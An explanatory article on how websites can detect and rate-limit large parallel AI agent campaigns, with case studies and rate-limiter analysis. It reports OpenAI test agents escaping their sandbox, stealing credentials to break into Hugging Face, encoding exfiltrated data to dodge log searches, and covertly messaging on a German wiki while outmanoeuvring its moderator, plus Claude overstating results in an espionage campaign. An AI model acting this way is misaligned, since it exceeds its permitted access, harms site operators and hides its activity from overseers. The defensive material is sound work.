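# Detecting and rate-limiting massively parallel AI agent campaigns against web infrastructure

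## What is a massively parallel agent campaign, and what does a website see of it?

A massively parallel agent campaign is a large set of AI agents that work towards one goal at the same time, through hundreds or thousands of separate visits to a website or online service. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as web requests or commands, over many steps. Some campaigns are hostile, such as an attempt to break into accounts. Others are ordinary business, such as copying every price in a shop's catalogue, but on a scale that the site's operator would rather not serve. In both cases each visitor does only a small part of the work, so a site that checks visitors one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

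A session is one continuous series of requests that a site attributes to one visitor. The site guesses, usually from a cookie or an IP address, so it may count one agent as several sessions, or several agents behind one office connection as a single session. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act as an account or service. Fan-out is the number of sessions or agents running at once for one task, account or operator. Either a person or a model can choose that number. OpenAI's models, for example, can start a few subagents and hand them parts of a task, according to its technical report on the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. A campaign is a set of sessions that serve a common goal, whether or not one operator directs them.

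### What one request reveals

Every visit reaches a site as a series of HTTP requests. Cloudflare describes a request as a message that a client, such as a browser, sends to a server to get a particular file. Much of the public data on web traffic comes from Cloudflare. Its network sits between visitors and more than 20% of the web, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*.

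The server receives the internet address that the request came from, and the site can look up the network behind that address. Cloudflare's *Glossary* defines such a network, or autonomous system, as a large network or group of networks with a single routing policy. Each one has an official number. A cloud company's network suggests a rented machine, and a home internet provider's network suggests a household. However, residential proxies pass other people's traffic through home connections, so a request that appears to come from a household may come from somewhere else. The address also gives a rough location, which is less reliable when the visitor uses a mobile network or privacy service.

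With each request, the client sends headers, short lines of text that name the browser, the preferred language and often the page the visitor came from. The client can put anything in these headers. In June 2026, 78.6% of automated requests and 68.3% of human requests named Chrome as the browser, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), a compilation of Cloudflare's data. If the visitor has logged in, the request also carries a token that ties it to an account. The server can record the page, the time and a few technical traits of the client that together make up a fingerprint.

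A website has to infer the common goal that makes a set of sessions a campaign. A request does not contain the instruction that a user gave the agent, the name of the person or company behind the request, or any sign that 900 other sessions are working on the same task.

### Three quantities

Three numbers describe the shape of a campaign: how many sessions run, how many requests each one makes, and how long each identity lasts before the campaign drops it for a new one. Identity here means whatever the site counts by, such as an address, an account or a key. Suppose that *n* sessions run at any moment, each sends *r* requests a minute, and each uses one identity at a time for *L* minutes and never returns to it. Then:

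- the site receives *n* × *r* requests a minute in total;
- each identity makes *r* × *L* requests in its whole life;
- a campaign that runs for *D* minutes uses up *n* × *D* / *L* identities.

The lifetime *L* does not appear in the first line. Shortening it makes every visitor look quieter and takes nothing off the total.

A campaign might run 1,000 sessions that each send two requests a minute for an hour and change address every five minutes. The site would receive 2,000 requests a minute, or 120,000 in the hour, but only ten from each address. A rule that blocks any address after 100 requests in an hour would block none of them. The same rule would block, within three seconds, a single program that sent the same load from one address. If the 1,000 sessions kept their addresses for the full hour, the rule would catch each of them after 50 minutes. Changing address every five minutes requires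 the campaign's operator to have 12,000 addresses instead of 1,000.

The total doesn't have to be high either. A large shop may not notice 2,000 extra requests a minute, and an intrusion can need far fewer. After the July break-in, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from one weekend, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. That averages about six events a minute over two days.

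### Four older kinds of automated traffic

Automated visitors are an old problem. According to Cloudflare's product documentation, bots copy a site's content, try stolen passwords in login forms, hoard stock and run up server costs. The definition of a campaign covers most of these activities, so it helps to specify how agent campaigns differ.

A distributed denial-of-service attack is a flood of traffic from many machines, meant to exhaust a server. It relies on volume alone, so the content of individual requests hardly matters, and Cloudflare's charts of network-level floods measure bytes. An agent campaign usually needs the server to stay up because the agents use its responses.

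A botnet is a collection of hijacked computers under one controller, and an agent campaign could in principle run on one. But a typical botnet runs the same script on every machine. Each copy takes the same steps in the same order and fails at the same point when the site changes a form, so a defender can understand all the copies by studying one.

In credential stuffing, attackers try stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. This causes many failed logins at the login page, so the defender knows where to look. Cloudflare, for instance, scans login requests for leaked credentials. An agent, by contrast, may try a leaked password as just one of many different steps.

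Bulk crawling means fetching large numbers of pages to copy or index them. A typical crawler reads pages and follows links, but does not log in, fill in forms or buy anything. The large operators give their crawlers names, such as Googlebot or OpenAI's GPTBot, and most say what they collect pages for. Some operators instead hide their crawlers by spreading requests across thousands of IP addresses. These crawlers differ from an agent campaign only in that a script, not a model, picks the next page.

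A script follows steps set in advance, whereas an agent reads each response before deciding what to do next. OpenAI concluded from the July incident that defenders should stop assuming that a sophisticated operation needs constant human direction or proceeds linearly. Agents can move from one task to the next without stopping, share what they find, continue another agent's work and try several approaches at once.

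A campaign might use forty agents to collect a shop's prices. One runs into a login page and tries the site's search box instead. Another finds the same prices in a public data feed and records this in a notes file that all forty can read. Within minutes the others stop browsing and fetch the feed. The shop's log shows forty sessions that took different paths through the site and then requested the same obscure feed. A rule the shop wrote to catch the browsing would miss the requests for the feed.

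None of this requires new techniques. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security analysis for defenders, noted that the Hugging Face break-in used ordinary methods, namely exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws. The new part was that agents combined these methods without supervision, in a test for which OpenAI had deliberately made the models less likely to refuse. SANS advises defenders to watch for machine accounts that behave like a very fast and tireless person.

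### Two hard cases

Suppose thousands of people ask their AI assistants to find the same discounted pair of shoes on the morning of a big sale. Within minutes, the shop receives thousands of short sessions on one product page, many of them from one cloud network, with identical headers. This counts as a campaign by the three quantities but not by the definition, because each session serves a different person and the shoppers are competing for the same stock. If one reseller instead sets a thousand agents to buy one pair each, the traffic may look identical, but it is a campaign because all the shoes go to the reseller. The shop may find that out only at the checkout, if the thousand orders share a payment card or a delivery address.

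Websites already receive requests from many unrelated users under a single bot name. ChatGPT, for example, uses the name ChatGPT-User when it fetches pages to answer people's questions. Using Cloudflare data, Elbeyoglu (2026) found in *AI Bot Traffic by Country* that ChatGPT-User made 54.7% of all AI-bot requests to Australian sites in October 2026, though a few large sites can shift a national figure like this. Shopping sites are the most likely to see such traffic, since they received 32.8% of AI-bot requests worldwide. Excluding six countries with anomalous data, Elbeyoglu also found that sites refused 34.9% of the fetches bots made on a user's behalf, compared with 18.1% of requests from crawlers that gather training data. Some of the refused requests may have come from impostors using a known bot's name.

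In the second case, a campaign arose without anyone planning it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were working on separate test tasks, and no one had told them to cooperate. OpenAI traced this cooperation to training, where some agents had left notes in shared systems, often as a memory aid. Other agents found the notes, sometimes inferred that they were not alone, and began to use the same systems to collaborate. The definition includes the words "whether or not one operator directs them" because requiring an operator's plan would exclude this incident, although Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in either way.

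It is harder to tell who belongs to a campaign here than in the shop. An agent joins when it starts to use or supply what the others need for the shared goal, which can happen halfway through a session. Running the same model on the same network is not enough. OpenAI could work out which agents had joined because it had their messages and written reasoning, but the website has only their requests.

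### How much traffic comes from bots and AI agents

Defenders have to look for campaigns in traffic that is already heavily automated. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (30 September 2026) reports that automated traffic makes up more than half of what reaches the sites on its network, and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part of it.

That "half" comes from Cloudflare, which scores each request and counts those scoring 1 to 29 as bot traffic and those scoring 30 or above as human. By default, its public statistics service, Radar, includes only requests for HTML, the files that hold the text and structure of web pages. It leaves out images, scripts, fonts and calls between programs. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that bots made 57.5% of requests on this count in the summer of 2026.

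The bots' share drops to little more than a third when the count includes every HTTP request on the same network. This is probably because a person's browser loads many images and scripts with each page, while most bots request only the page. In Elbeyoglu's data, 73% of AI-bot requests in October were for HTML, which fits this explanation. The French security company Thales puts the bots' share at 53%, but TechnologyChecker explains that this figure covers the applications Thales defends, where automated abuse is concentrated.

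| Bots' share | What the count covers | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57.5% | Requests for web pages (HTML) on Cloudflare's network | Summer 2026 | Osmonbekov |
| 35.5% | All HTTP requests on Cloudflare's network | July to September 2026 | TechnologyChecker |
| 39.3% | All HTTP requests on Cloudflare's network | October 2026 | Elbeyoglu |
| 53% | Traffic to applications that Thales defends | Report of 2026 | Osmonbekov |

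The rise to 39.3% in October may not reflect a change in behaviour. TechnologyChecker found that the share jumped on 24 September in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and suspects that Cloudflare changed how it classifies requests. Elbeyoglu found that the AI-bot figures for six countries on four continents were almost identical from that week on, and suspects that one very large source of traffic caused this. Both findings may reflect the same event.

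None of these figures isolates AI agents. Cloudflare recognises AI bots by the names in their request headers. It found that in 2025 these bots made 4.2% of requests for HTML, and that Googlebot, which crawls for both search and AI training, made another 4.5%. Most AI-bot traffic is crawling. Elbeyoglu attributes 43.6% of AI-bot requests in October 2026 to training crawlers, 39.3% to crawlers with mixed purposes such as Googlebot, 11.6% to AI search, and only 3.9% to bots that fetch a page because a user asked for something. Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms is growing quickly from that small base. Osmonbekov cites the security firm HUMAN Security, which measured a rise of 7,851% in a year, or roughly eightyfold.

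All the counts miss some agents. Detection systems pick up traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known signature, as Osmonbekov notes, and agents often do neither when they use an ordinary browser the way a person does. In its statistics, Cloudflare counts such an agent as human if its score is 30 or higher, so a campaign that passes for ordinary visitors adds to the human share.

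## What did recorded campaigns look like to those who received them?

The best evidence of how a campaign appears to the people who have to deal with it comes from a few cases in which a victim, an AI company or outside researchers published a dated account. Traffic statistics cannot show this. OpenAI's agents carried out two of these campaigns in 2026 without any person directing them. In an earlier case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, human spies chose the targets and left most of the work to agents.

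### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The agents inferred that Hugging Face, where anyone can upload AI models and datasets, might hold material about the exercises. Hugging Face believes they came to steal the solutions, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. The three investigated for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, and OpenAI gave them access to the agents' transcripts.

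The first steps looked like normal use of Hugging Face. On 10 July, according to OpenAI, one agent found 14 working access tokens of Hugging Face users in a public dataset. It posted them on an improvised message board, where other agents could use them to make requests as those users. Early on Saturday 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset and three minutes later requested a preview of its first rows. Both actions are routine on the site, but this dataset made the server that prepared the preview include its own settings in the response, among them credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems. At 16:07 UTC the agents ran their first command on one of these servers. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator rights on several computing clusters.

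Much of the later traffic also looked ordinary. The agents ran code on 41 servers without contacting them directly. A control script fetched instructions every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site and uploaded the results there. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that the agents also used public text-sharing and request-logging services. Some security tools judge outgoing traffic by the reputation of its destination, and these services have good reputations. The agents had encoded what they sent, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest after reproducing the encoding.

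Hugging Face has given two accounts of how it noticed the break-in. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company credited a system in which a language model sorts security alerts, and said the correlation between several alerts exposed the break-in. According to noze's summary of the company's longer account of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), several security tools raised alerts during the attack, but their severity stayed too low and the alerts were not connected while the attack was running. Both accounts can be true if the correlation came late.

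The last recovered action dates from 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. It came 58 hours after the first server leaked its credentials and 46 hours after the first command. The team fixed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay. The agents had opened five datasets connected with the exercises and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

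### 17,600 actions by about 700 agents

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, the first at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, according to the company's summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The first disclosure had placed the break-in on a single weekend, but the full log covers almost 108 hours, with an average of about 163 actions an hour, or fewer than three a minute. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 agents took part, so each averaged about 25 actions over four and a half days, as many commands as a person could type in half an hour.

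Those averages smooth out large swings. The hourly rates are the daily counts in noze's summary divided by the number of hours the log covers on each day.

| Day | Recovered actions | Actions an hour | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 175 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up communications |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 47 | Quiet reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 320 | Breaking in and spreading through the clusters |
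| 12 July | 3,892 | 162 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| 13 July, to 14:14 | 1,130 | 79 | Copying data and removing traces |

The log is also incomplete, because Hugging Face rebuilt it mainly from records that it could only partly retrieve. Those records were on a third party's sandbox, an isolated computing environment that the agents had taken over as their base. The log also includes activity that Hugging Face could only learn of afterwards, since much of what the agents did on 9 July never touched its servers. The figure of 163 actions an hour therefore measures the attackers' activity rather than the traffic that reached Hugging Face.

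Actions also can't be counted as web requests. Most of the recovered actions are commands typed into a computer, and one command may send no requests or start a program that sends thousands. A script that fetches instructions every five seconds makes 17,280 requests a day from a single server, nearly as many as there are actions in the whole log.

Hugging Face could not tell from its own evidence how many agents it was dealing with. On 16 July it described an "autonomous agent framework" that operated through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, and said it did not know which model the framework used. Eleven days later, its timeline still referred to "the agent" in the singular. Counting internet addresses would probably have suggested far fewer than 700 visitors, because the agents used the captured sandbox as a base for the entire campaign.

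Wijk and colleagues based their estimate of 700 on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The investigators used AI tools that they call "often-unreliable" for much of the reading, and their data did not cover a small part of the activity, so the figure is rough. The timing is better supported, because messages on the board peaked on 11 July, the same day as the actions in Hugging Face's log.

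### OpenAI's missed signals

OpenAI's own systems raised alarms two weeks before the break-in. The agents were supposed to work separately and without free access to the internet, but they could all install software from a shared package server. OpenAI had given many of its test runs the same credential for that server. The agents discovered that this credential let them leave notes for one another there. It also made hundreds of agents look like one user.

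In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find open services. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop.

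Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the server and it went down. An alert the next day led responders to an unauthorised account and other evidence that agents had gained administrator control of the server. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and had a rebuilt server running within about five and a half hours of starting the incident response. The tests resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time how significant the agents' communication was. The responders had treated the incident as a compromised server and repaired it, and the agents soon found another way to leave messages there.

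Stopping the run on 27 June probably would not have protected Hugging Face on its own, because the agents that attacked it belonged to runs that started on or after 7 July. Some of these agents used a model that had trained while the message board was open, and they recreated the board by a different method after the repair. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would have had to recognise the cooperation between agents as the problem and keep later runs from starting.

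On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Neither side yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual identity-related calls from accounts connected with the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, when they still had no indication of a link to Hugging Face.

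The link emerged only when the two companies compared their evidence on 20 July. OpenAI had found credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored in an account at an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account in its own investigation. By 20 July, 23 days had passed since the port-sweep alert and 11 since the first action in Hugging Face's log. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

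### A dormant German wiki, May to July 2026

In the second campaign, agents began using DSEWiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers, as a message board in the spring of 2026. The wiki had received 20 edits in the previous decade. The campaign involved no stolen data and no security team. The researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen found the posts in late August and described them on 4 September in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The researchers believe this group was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI also calls the two incidents unrelated.

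The agents were working on timed research questions and were allowed to read the web but not write to it. Some old wiki software, however, accepts edits through the same kind of request that normally fetches a page. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, suspects that OpenAI's filter allowed such requests because it treated them as reads. The agents used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions.

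The researchers found about 18,000 posts. Ars Technica counts 3,700 names, all made up by the agents, which gives an average of about five posts per name over six weeks. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter for Reuters, gives a somewhat lower count of more than 15,000 edits on DSEWiki, which would be about four per name. With either count, a limit of 20 posts per name would not have stopped the average name. Names also don't reliably identify agents, since one agent could use several names or take over another's.

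The campaign was obvious from the site's total number of edits. By Willison's count, the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, an average of one every 47 seconds, on a site that had been getting two a year. The source of the traffic was also a clue, since Seetharaman and Satter report that the researchers used public server logs to trace much of the activity to Microsoft's Azure cloud. A limit on edits to the whole wiki, or on edits from any one cloud network, would have caught the campaign on the first busy day. Either limit would have blocked almost nobody by mistake, because the site had so few human editors.

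DSEWiki was an unusually easy case in that respect. On a wiki with 100,000 edits a day, the same campaign would have added less than 2% to the total, and a busy site usually has legitimate users on the large cloud networks as well. The agents were also open about what they were, which a hostile operator would be unlikely to allow. They called themselves and one another agents, and about half chose names that suggested a connection with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".

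A moderator discovered the messages on 2 June, nine days after the first successful post and two weeks before the busiest period, and began to delete them. On 19 June an agent observed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and created a backup page with a name beginning with ZZZ, which the moderator would reach last. The moderator was working through the pages by hand, while the agents read the results and adjusted. Helmut Leitner, the site's host, told Satter and Seetharaman that the wiki's operator spent hours on the clean-up. Their article, *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, also reports traces of the agents on more than ten other websites.

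The posting probably ended because of something OpenAI did. Visitors from addresses that the researchers link to the company first came to the wiki on 21 June, and the agents stopped the next day, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. On 26 June, visits came from 33 such addresses, and the port-sweep alert followed a day later. By the end of June, OpenAI had indications of two separate groups of agents communicating where they should not. Leitner said in September that the company had never been in touch.

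The researchers can describe what the agents wrote but not why, because OpenAI has not released the agents' reasoning. The wiki saved only edits longer than 64 characters, and the researchers could not recover a few of the deleted pages.

### An espionage campaign directed by people

The third case is the hardest to describe from the targets' side, because the account comes from Anthropic, whose model the attackers used. In mid-September 2025, the company noticed suspicious use of its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

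Human operators picked the targets, and their software divided each operation into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job seemed legitimate on its own. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one of its examples, the agents worked for one to four hours to find a weakness and prepare an attack, and a person then took two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the next step. Operators made perhaps four to six such decisions in each operation.

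At the peak the AI made thousands of requests, often several a second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day after publication. The difference matters to defenders because thousands of requests a second could overwhelm a server, while several a second, divided among many targets, might go unnoticed. If the agents sent three requests a second, spread evenly over 30 organisations, each organisation would receive one request every ten seconds. A single person opening a web page can cause dozens at once. Anthropic did not publish how the requests were distributed, and some targets may have received far more than others.

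The attackers mostly used freely available security-testing tools, so a target's logs would have contained the kind of scanning that public servers receive constantly. Anthropic detected the group through sustained activity on the group's accounts, then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. It has not said whether any targets noticed the intrusion themselves.

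Unlike any of the targets, Anthropic could examine the group's use of Claude against all of them together, but it saw only the part of the operation that ran through its own model. It also found that Claude often exaggerated its results, for instance by reporting stolen credentials that did not work. The operators had to check these claims, which slowed them down.

### Two smaller cases from 2026

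In a later criminal case, one person used two AI platforms over about seven weeks against nine Mexican government bodies, according to ai-era.pages.dev's *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach*. Neither AI provider could have seen the whole campaign from its own records, which suggests how easily an attacker can keep a single provider from seeing everything. The security firm Gambit Security disclosed the campaign in February 2026 after recovering material belonging to the attacker. The details are secondhand and less certain than those of the other cases.

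A post on DEV Community recounts another intrusion, investigated by the security firm Sysdig, in which an agent made 12 different calls to a cloud service from 11 addresses. The agent sent its calls through Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs small programs on Cloudflare's network, so the changing addresses may be a by-product of that service rather than the skilled evasion the post describes. Either way, a defender who counts calls by address would see barely more than one call per address.

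### The cases compared

The table lists OpenAI as a separate recipient because the early part of the campaign that reached Hugging Face hit OpenAI's systems. The "identities" are whatever units the recipient could have used for counting.

| Recipient | Sessions or agents | Identities | Duration | First signal | Time to response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 700 agents, a number it could not see | 14 exposed user tokens, then stolen internal credentials | 4.5 days | Several security alerts that did not come together during the attack | Network access cut 58 hours after the first server gave away credentials |
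| OpenAI | About 1,200 agents on the main message board in July | One credential shared by many test runs until early July | May to July 2026 | Staff saw the message board in late May; port-sweep alert on 27 June | Runs stopped on 19 July, 22 days after the port-sweep alert |
| DSEWiki | Number of agents unknown; about 18,000 posts | About 3,700 invented names; much of the activity came from one cloud network | About six weeks | A moderator saw the posts after nine days | Deletions began at once; posting largely stopped 20 days later, probably because of OpenAI |
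| About 30 espionage targets | Number not published | Several accounts at Anthropic; identities seen by the targets not published | Not published | Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude | Anthropic banned accounts and notified victims over the next ten days |

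## Why do limits on each address or account fail, and what can a rate limiter still do?

A rate limiter counts requests and delays or refuses those above a set number in a set time. It groups the requests it counts by a key, such as the visitor's address. Cloudflare's first rate limiter, which Desgats describes in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, kept a separate count for each client address. A campaign with enough addresses can keep each one under the limit, however carefully the site counts. The agents on the German wiki similarly spread their posts across names, averaging about five posts under each.

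### Token buckets and windows

Many rate limiters use a method called the token bucket. Each key has a bucket that holds at most *b* tokens, and new tokens arrive at a steady rate *r* until the bucket is full. Every request removes one token. When the bucket is empty, the limiter refuses requests until another token arrives. A visitor who has been idle can therefore send *b* requests at once, but after that only as fast as the tokens come in. In any period of length *t*, one key can make at most

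*b* + *rt*

requests, the *b* tokens it had saved and the *rt* that arrived in the meantime. In the textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, this ceiling appears on a graph as a straight line that a compliant sender's running total never crosses.

Suppose a site allows each address 60 requests a minute, using a token bucket that gains one token a second and holds up to ten. An address can make up to 70 requests in its first minute and 3,610 in its first hour, so the burst matters only over short periods.

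Let's Encrypt, which issues more than 340,000 free certificates an hour for websites to use for encrypted connections, uses a compact version of this method. As Frank (2025) explains in *Scaling Our Rate Limits to Prepare for a Billion Active Certificates*, its limiter stores one timestamp for each key, the time when the next request would be due at the steady rate. Each accepted request moves that time forward by one interval. The limiter refuses a request if the due time is further ahead than the permitted burst allows.

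A simpler limiter uses a fixed window, counting the requests in the current minute and resetting to zero when the next minute begins. With a limit of 60, a client can send 60 requests in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next. Long windows can also cause long lockouts. When most of Let's Encrypt's limits ran for a week, a subscriber who repeated the same request could use up the whole allowance in moments and be unable to get a certificate for days.

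A sliding window counts the requests made in the last 60 seconds. An exact count requires storing the time of every request, which takes a lot of memory, so Cloudflare estimated it from two counters, one for the previous minute and one for the current minute. In Desgats's example, a client made 42 requests in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of the current one. Three quarters of the previous minute still falls within the last 60 seconds, so the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, just under that site's limit of 50. The estimate assumes that the 42 requests were evenly spread over the minute, but in a test on 400 million requests from 270,000 sources, the limiter wrongly allowed or refused only 0.003% of requests.

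These methods handle bursts differently and use different amounts of computing resources, but they all let through a client that sends ten requests a minute.

### What many identities do to the ceiling

Now suppose that 1,200 sessions, each with its own address, send ten requests each to the site's password-reset page in one minute. The site receives 12,000 requests, and the limiter stops none of them. Because every address has its own bucket, *N* addresses can together make

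*N*(*b* + *rt*)

requests. For 1,200 addresses, that is 84,000 in the first minute. The campaign is using a seventh of what the site's own rule permits.

A stricter limit does little against an operator with 1,200 addresses. At 70 requests per address, the operator needs only 172 addresses to send 12,000 requests in a minute. If the site halves both the refill rate and the bucket, the operator needs 343. The limit would have to fall below ten requests a minute to block any of this traffic, and a person's browser can easily send more than that while loading one page.

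Acquiring many identities to get around a limit on each one is called a Sybil attack. The limit doesn't prevent the attack, but it makes the operator pay for more identities. It works if an address costs the operator more than its 70 requests are worth, but if addresses are nearly free, it only stops people who have just one.

Short-lived identities make matters worse because each new one starts with a full bucket. An address used for five seconds can send 15 requests, ten of them from the initial burst. A site can start unknown visitors with a nearly empty bucket, but then pages load slowly for every genuine newcomer.

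The same formula applies to accounts, so a site that limits each account also has to limit how fast anyone can create accounts. Let's Encrypt requires no contact details, so an account takes almost no effort to create. Under its *Rate Limits*, an operator can create up to ten accounts from one address every three hours, and the allowance refills by one every 18 minutes. By the formula, an operator starting with a full allowance could create 20 accounts from one address in the first three hours. Creating 1,200 accounts in that time would take 60 addresses, so the limit on accounts is weak when addresses are easy to get.

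### Address blocks in IPv6

IPv4, the older addressing system, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so they cost money. IPv6 addresses are 128 bits long, and internet providers hand them out in large blocks. One home connection commonly has at least one /64, a block of about 18 quintillion addresses that share their first 64 bits. If a limiter gives each IPv6 address its own bucket, *N* is effectively unlimited.

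Ordinary users can get round a per-address limit without trying, because an IPv6 privacy feature regularly changes their devices' addresses. On a mailing list of RIPE, the European network operators' forum, Nick (2024) pointed out that a daily limit of 1,000 contact records per address would not, by default, apply to these users. The common remedy is to apply the limit to each address in IPv4 and each /64 block in IPv6.

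However, one customer may hold far more than a /64. Let's Encrypt also limits each /48, which contains 65,536 /64s, to 500 new accounts every three hours. It does so because it is not uncommon for one person to have a whole /48, according to a comment in its code quoted in *Rate Limit with IPv6*, a forum thread started by Knight. If the only limit were ten accounts per address, 1,200 addresses in one /48 could create 12,000 accounts in a single burst, instead of the 500 that the /48 limit allows.

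No single size of IPv6 block corresponds to one person on every network. In another Let's Encrypt forum thread, *Rate-lmits spanning multiple entities*, a participant objected that a limit on each /48 would push people to obtain even larger blocks and punish those who didn't. Someone replied that the size was indeed somewhat arbitrary, but that they saw no evidence that the problem was common in practice. Networks also divide their blocks differently. *Using DHCPv6 Prefix Delegation (DHCPv6-PD) to Allocate Unique IPv6 Prefixes per Client* (Colitti, Linkova and Ma, 2024) describes offices and public Wi-Fi networks that give each device its own block, whereas other networks put all their devices in one /64. A sensible site would set a tight limit on small blocks and a looser one on the large blocks that contain them, as Let's Encrypt does for new accounts.

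### Counting what a campaign cannot cheaply multiply

If the 1,200 sessions all run on one cloud company's network, the site can detect them by counting password resets per network, because that network would suddenly send 12,000 in a minute. But if the operator spreads the sessions over 300 networks, each carries four sessions and sends 40 requests a minute. A large internet provider may well send 40 a minute on an ordinary day, so a limit low enough to stop the campaign would also block the provider's customers.

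Counting requests to each page still works, because the operator can rent more addresses but must send every password-reset request to the same page. If that page normally receives 200 requests a minute, the campaign adds 60 times that number, whatever addresses and networks it uses.

The general rule is to count by something the campaign cannot easily get more of. In 2015, for example, Let's Encrypt decided to limit how many certificates it issued each week for each registered domain. Frank calls registered domains "a limited resource with real costs". A certificate for new.blog.example.co.uk counts toward the limit for example.co.uk, the part someone had to register, because the owner can create any number of names beneath it for free. Counting IPv6 addresses by block follows the same reasoning.

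A site can also count requests by their outcome. Let's Encrypt found that nearly half of attempts to order a certificate came from "zombie clients", programs that kept trying and almost never succeeded, often because a domain had expired. In late 2024, it began counting consecutive failures for each pair of account and domain and pausing pairs that kept failing. According to Frank, this saved considerable resources without disrupting legitimate traffic.

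Limits on failures can be much stricter than limits on requests because honest visitors rarely fail many times in a row. Suppose that nine in ten of the campaign's password resets name an account that doesn't exist, and the site allows each address three such failures an hour. The average session gets through three or four requests before the limiter stops it, so the site handles about 4,000 requests instead of 12,000. More addresses would still raise the total, but each would add only a third as many requests as before. The limit would barely slow an operator who had an accurate list of accounts.

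A rate limiter can also base its limits on how much computing work each request requires. A search that takes a second of computing time might use 50 tokens, and a stored page only one. The site can then limit the total work it does for unknown visitors, however many there are. It can also limit how many requests one customer can run at the same time, which directly restricts fan-out if the sessions share an account.

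This table compares the keys for the example.

| Key | Highest count in the minute | Does a limit stop the campaign? | Who else a working limit would affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | 10 | Not at 60 a minute | Most visitors, if the limit were below 10 |
| Network, all sessions on one | 12,000 | Yes | Other users of that network |
| Network, sessions spread over 300 | 40 | Only with a very low limit | Customers of every large provider |
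| Account whose password is to be reset | 1, if each request names a different account | No | Not applicable |
| Failures by address | 9 | Partly | People who repeatedly mistype their account name |
| Password-reset page | 12,200, including 200 from honest users | Yes | Everyone who needs a new password |

Counting requests by page works only if the campaign needs a page that normally gets little traffic. If the 12,000 requests went to 12,000 different product pages, each page would receive just one more request than usual. The site could count all product pages together, but if they normally receive 100,000 requests a minute, the campaign adds only 12%, which may be hard to distinguish from normal daily variation. Many campaigns have to pass through a chokepoint, such as a login, checkout or export function, but copying a public catalogue may not require any of these.

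### The price of a limit on the whole page

The limiter can't distinguish the legitimate requests among the 12,200 for a password reset. Suppose the site caps the page at 600 requests a minute, three times the normal load, and the limiter picks at random. Each request then has a 4.9% chance of getting through, so about ten of the 200 legitimate requests succeed. Someone who tries once a minute would need about 20 attempts on average.

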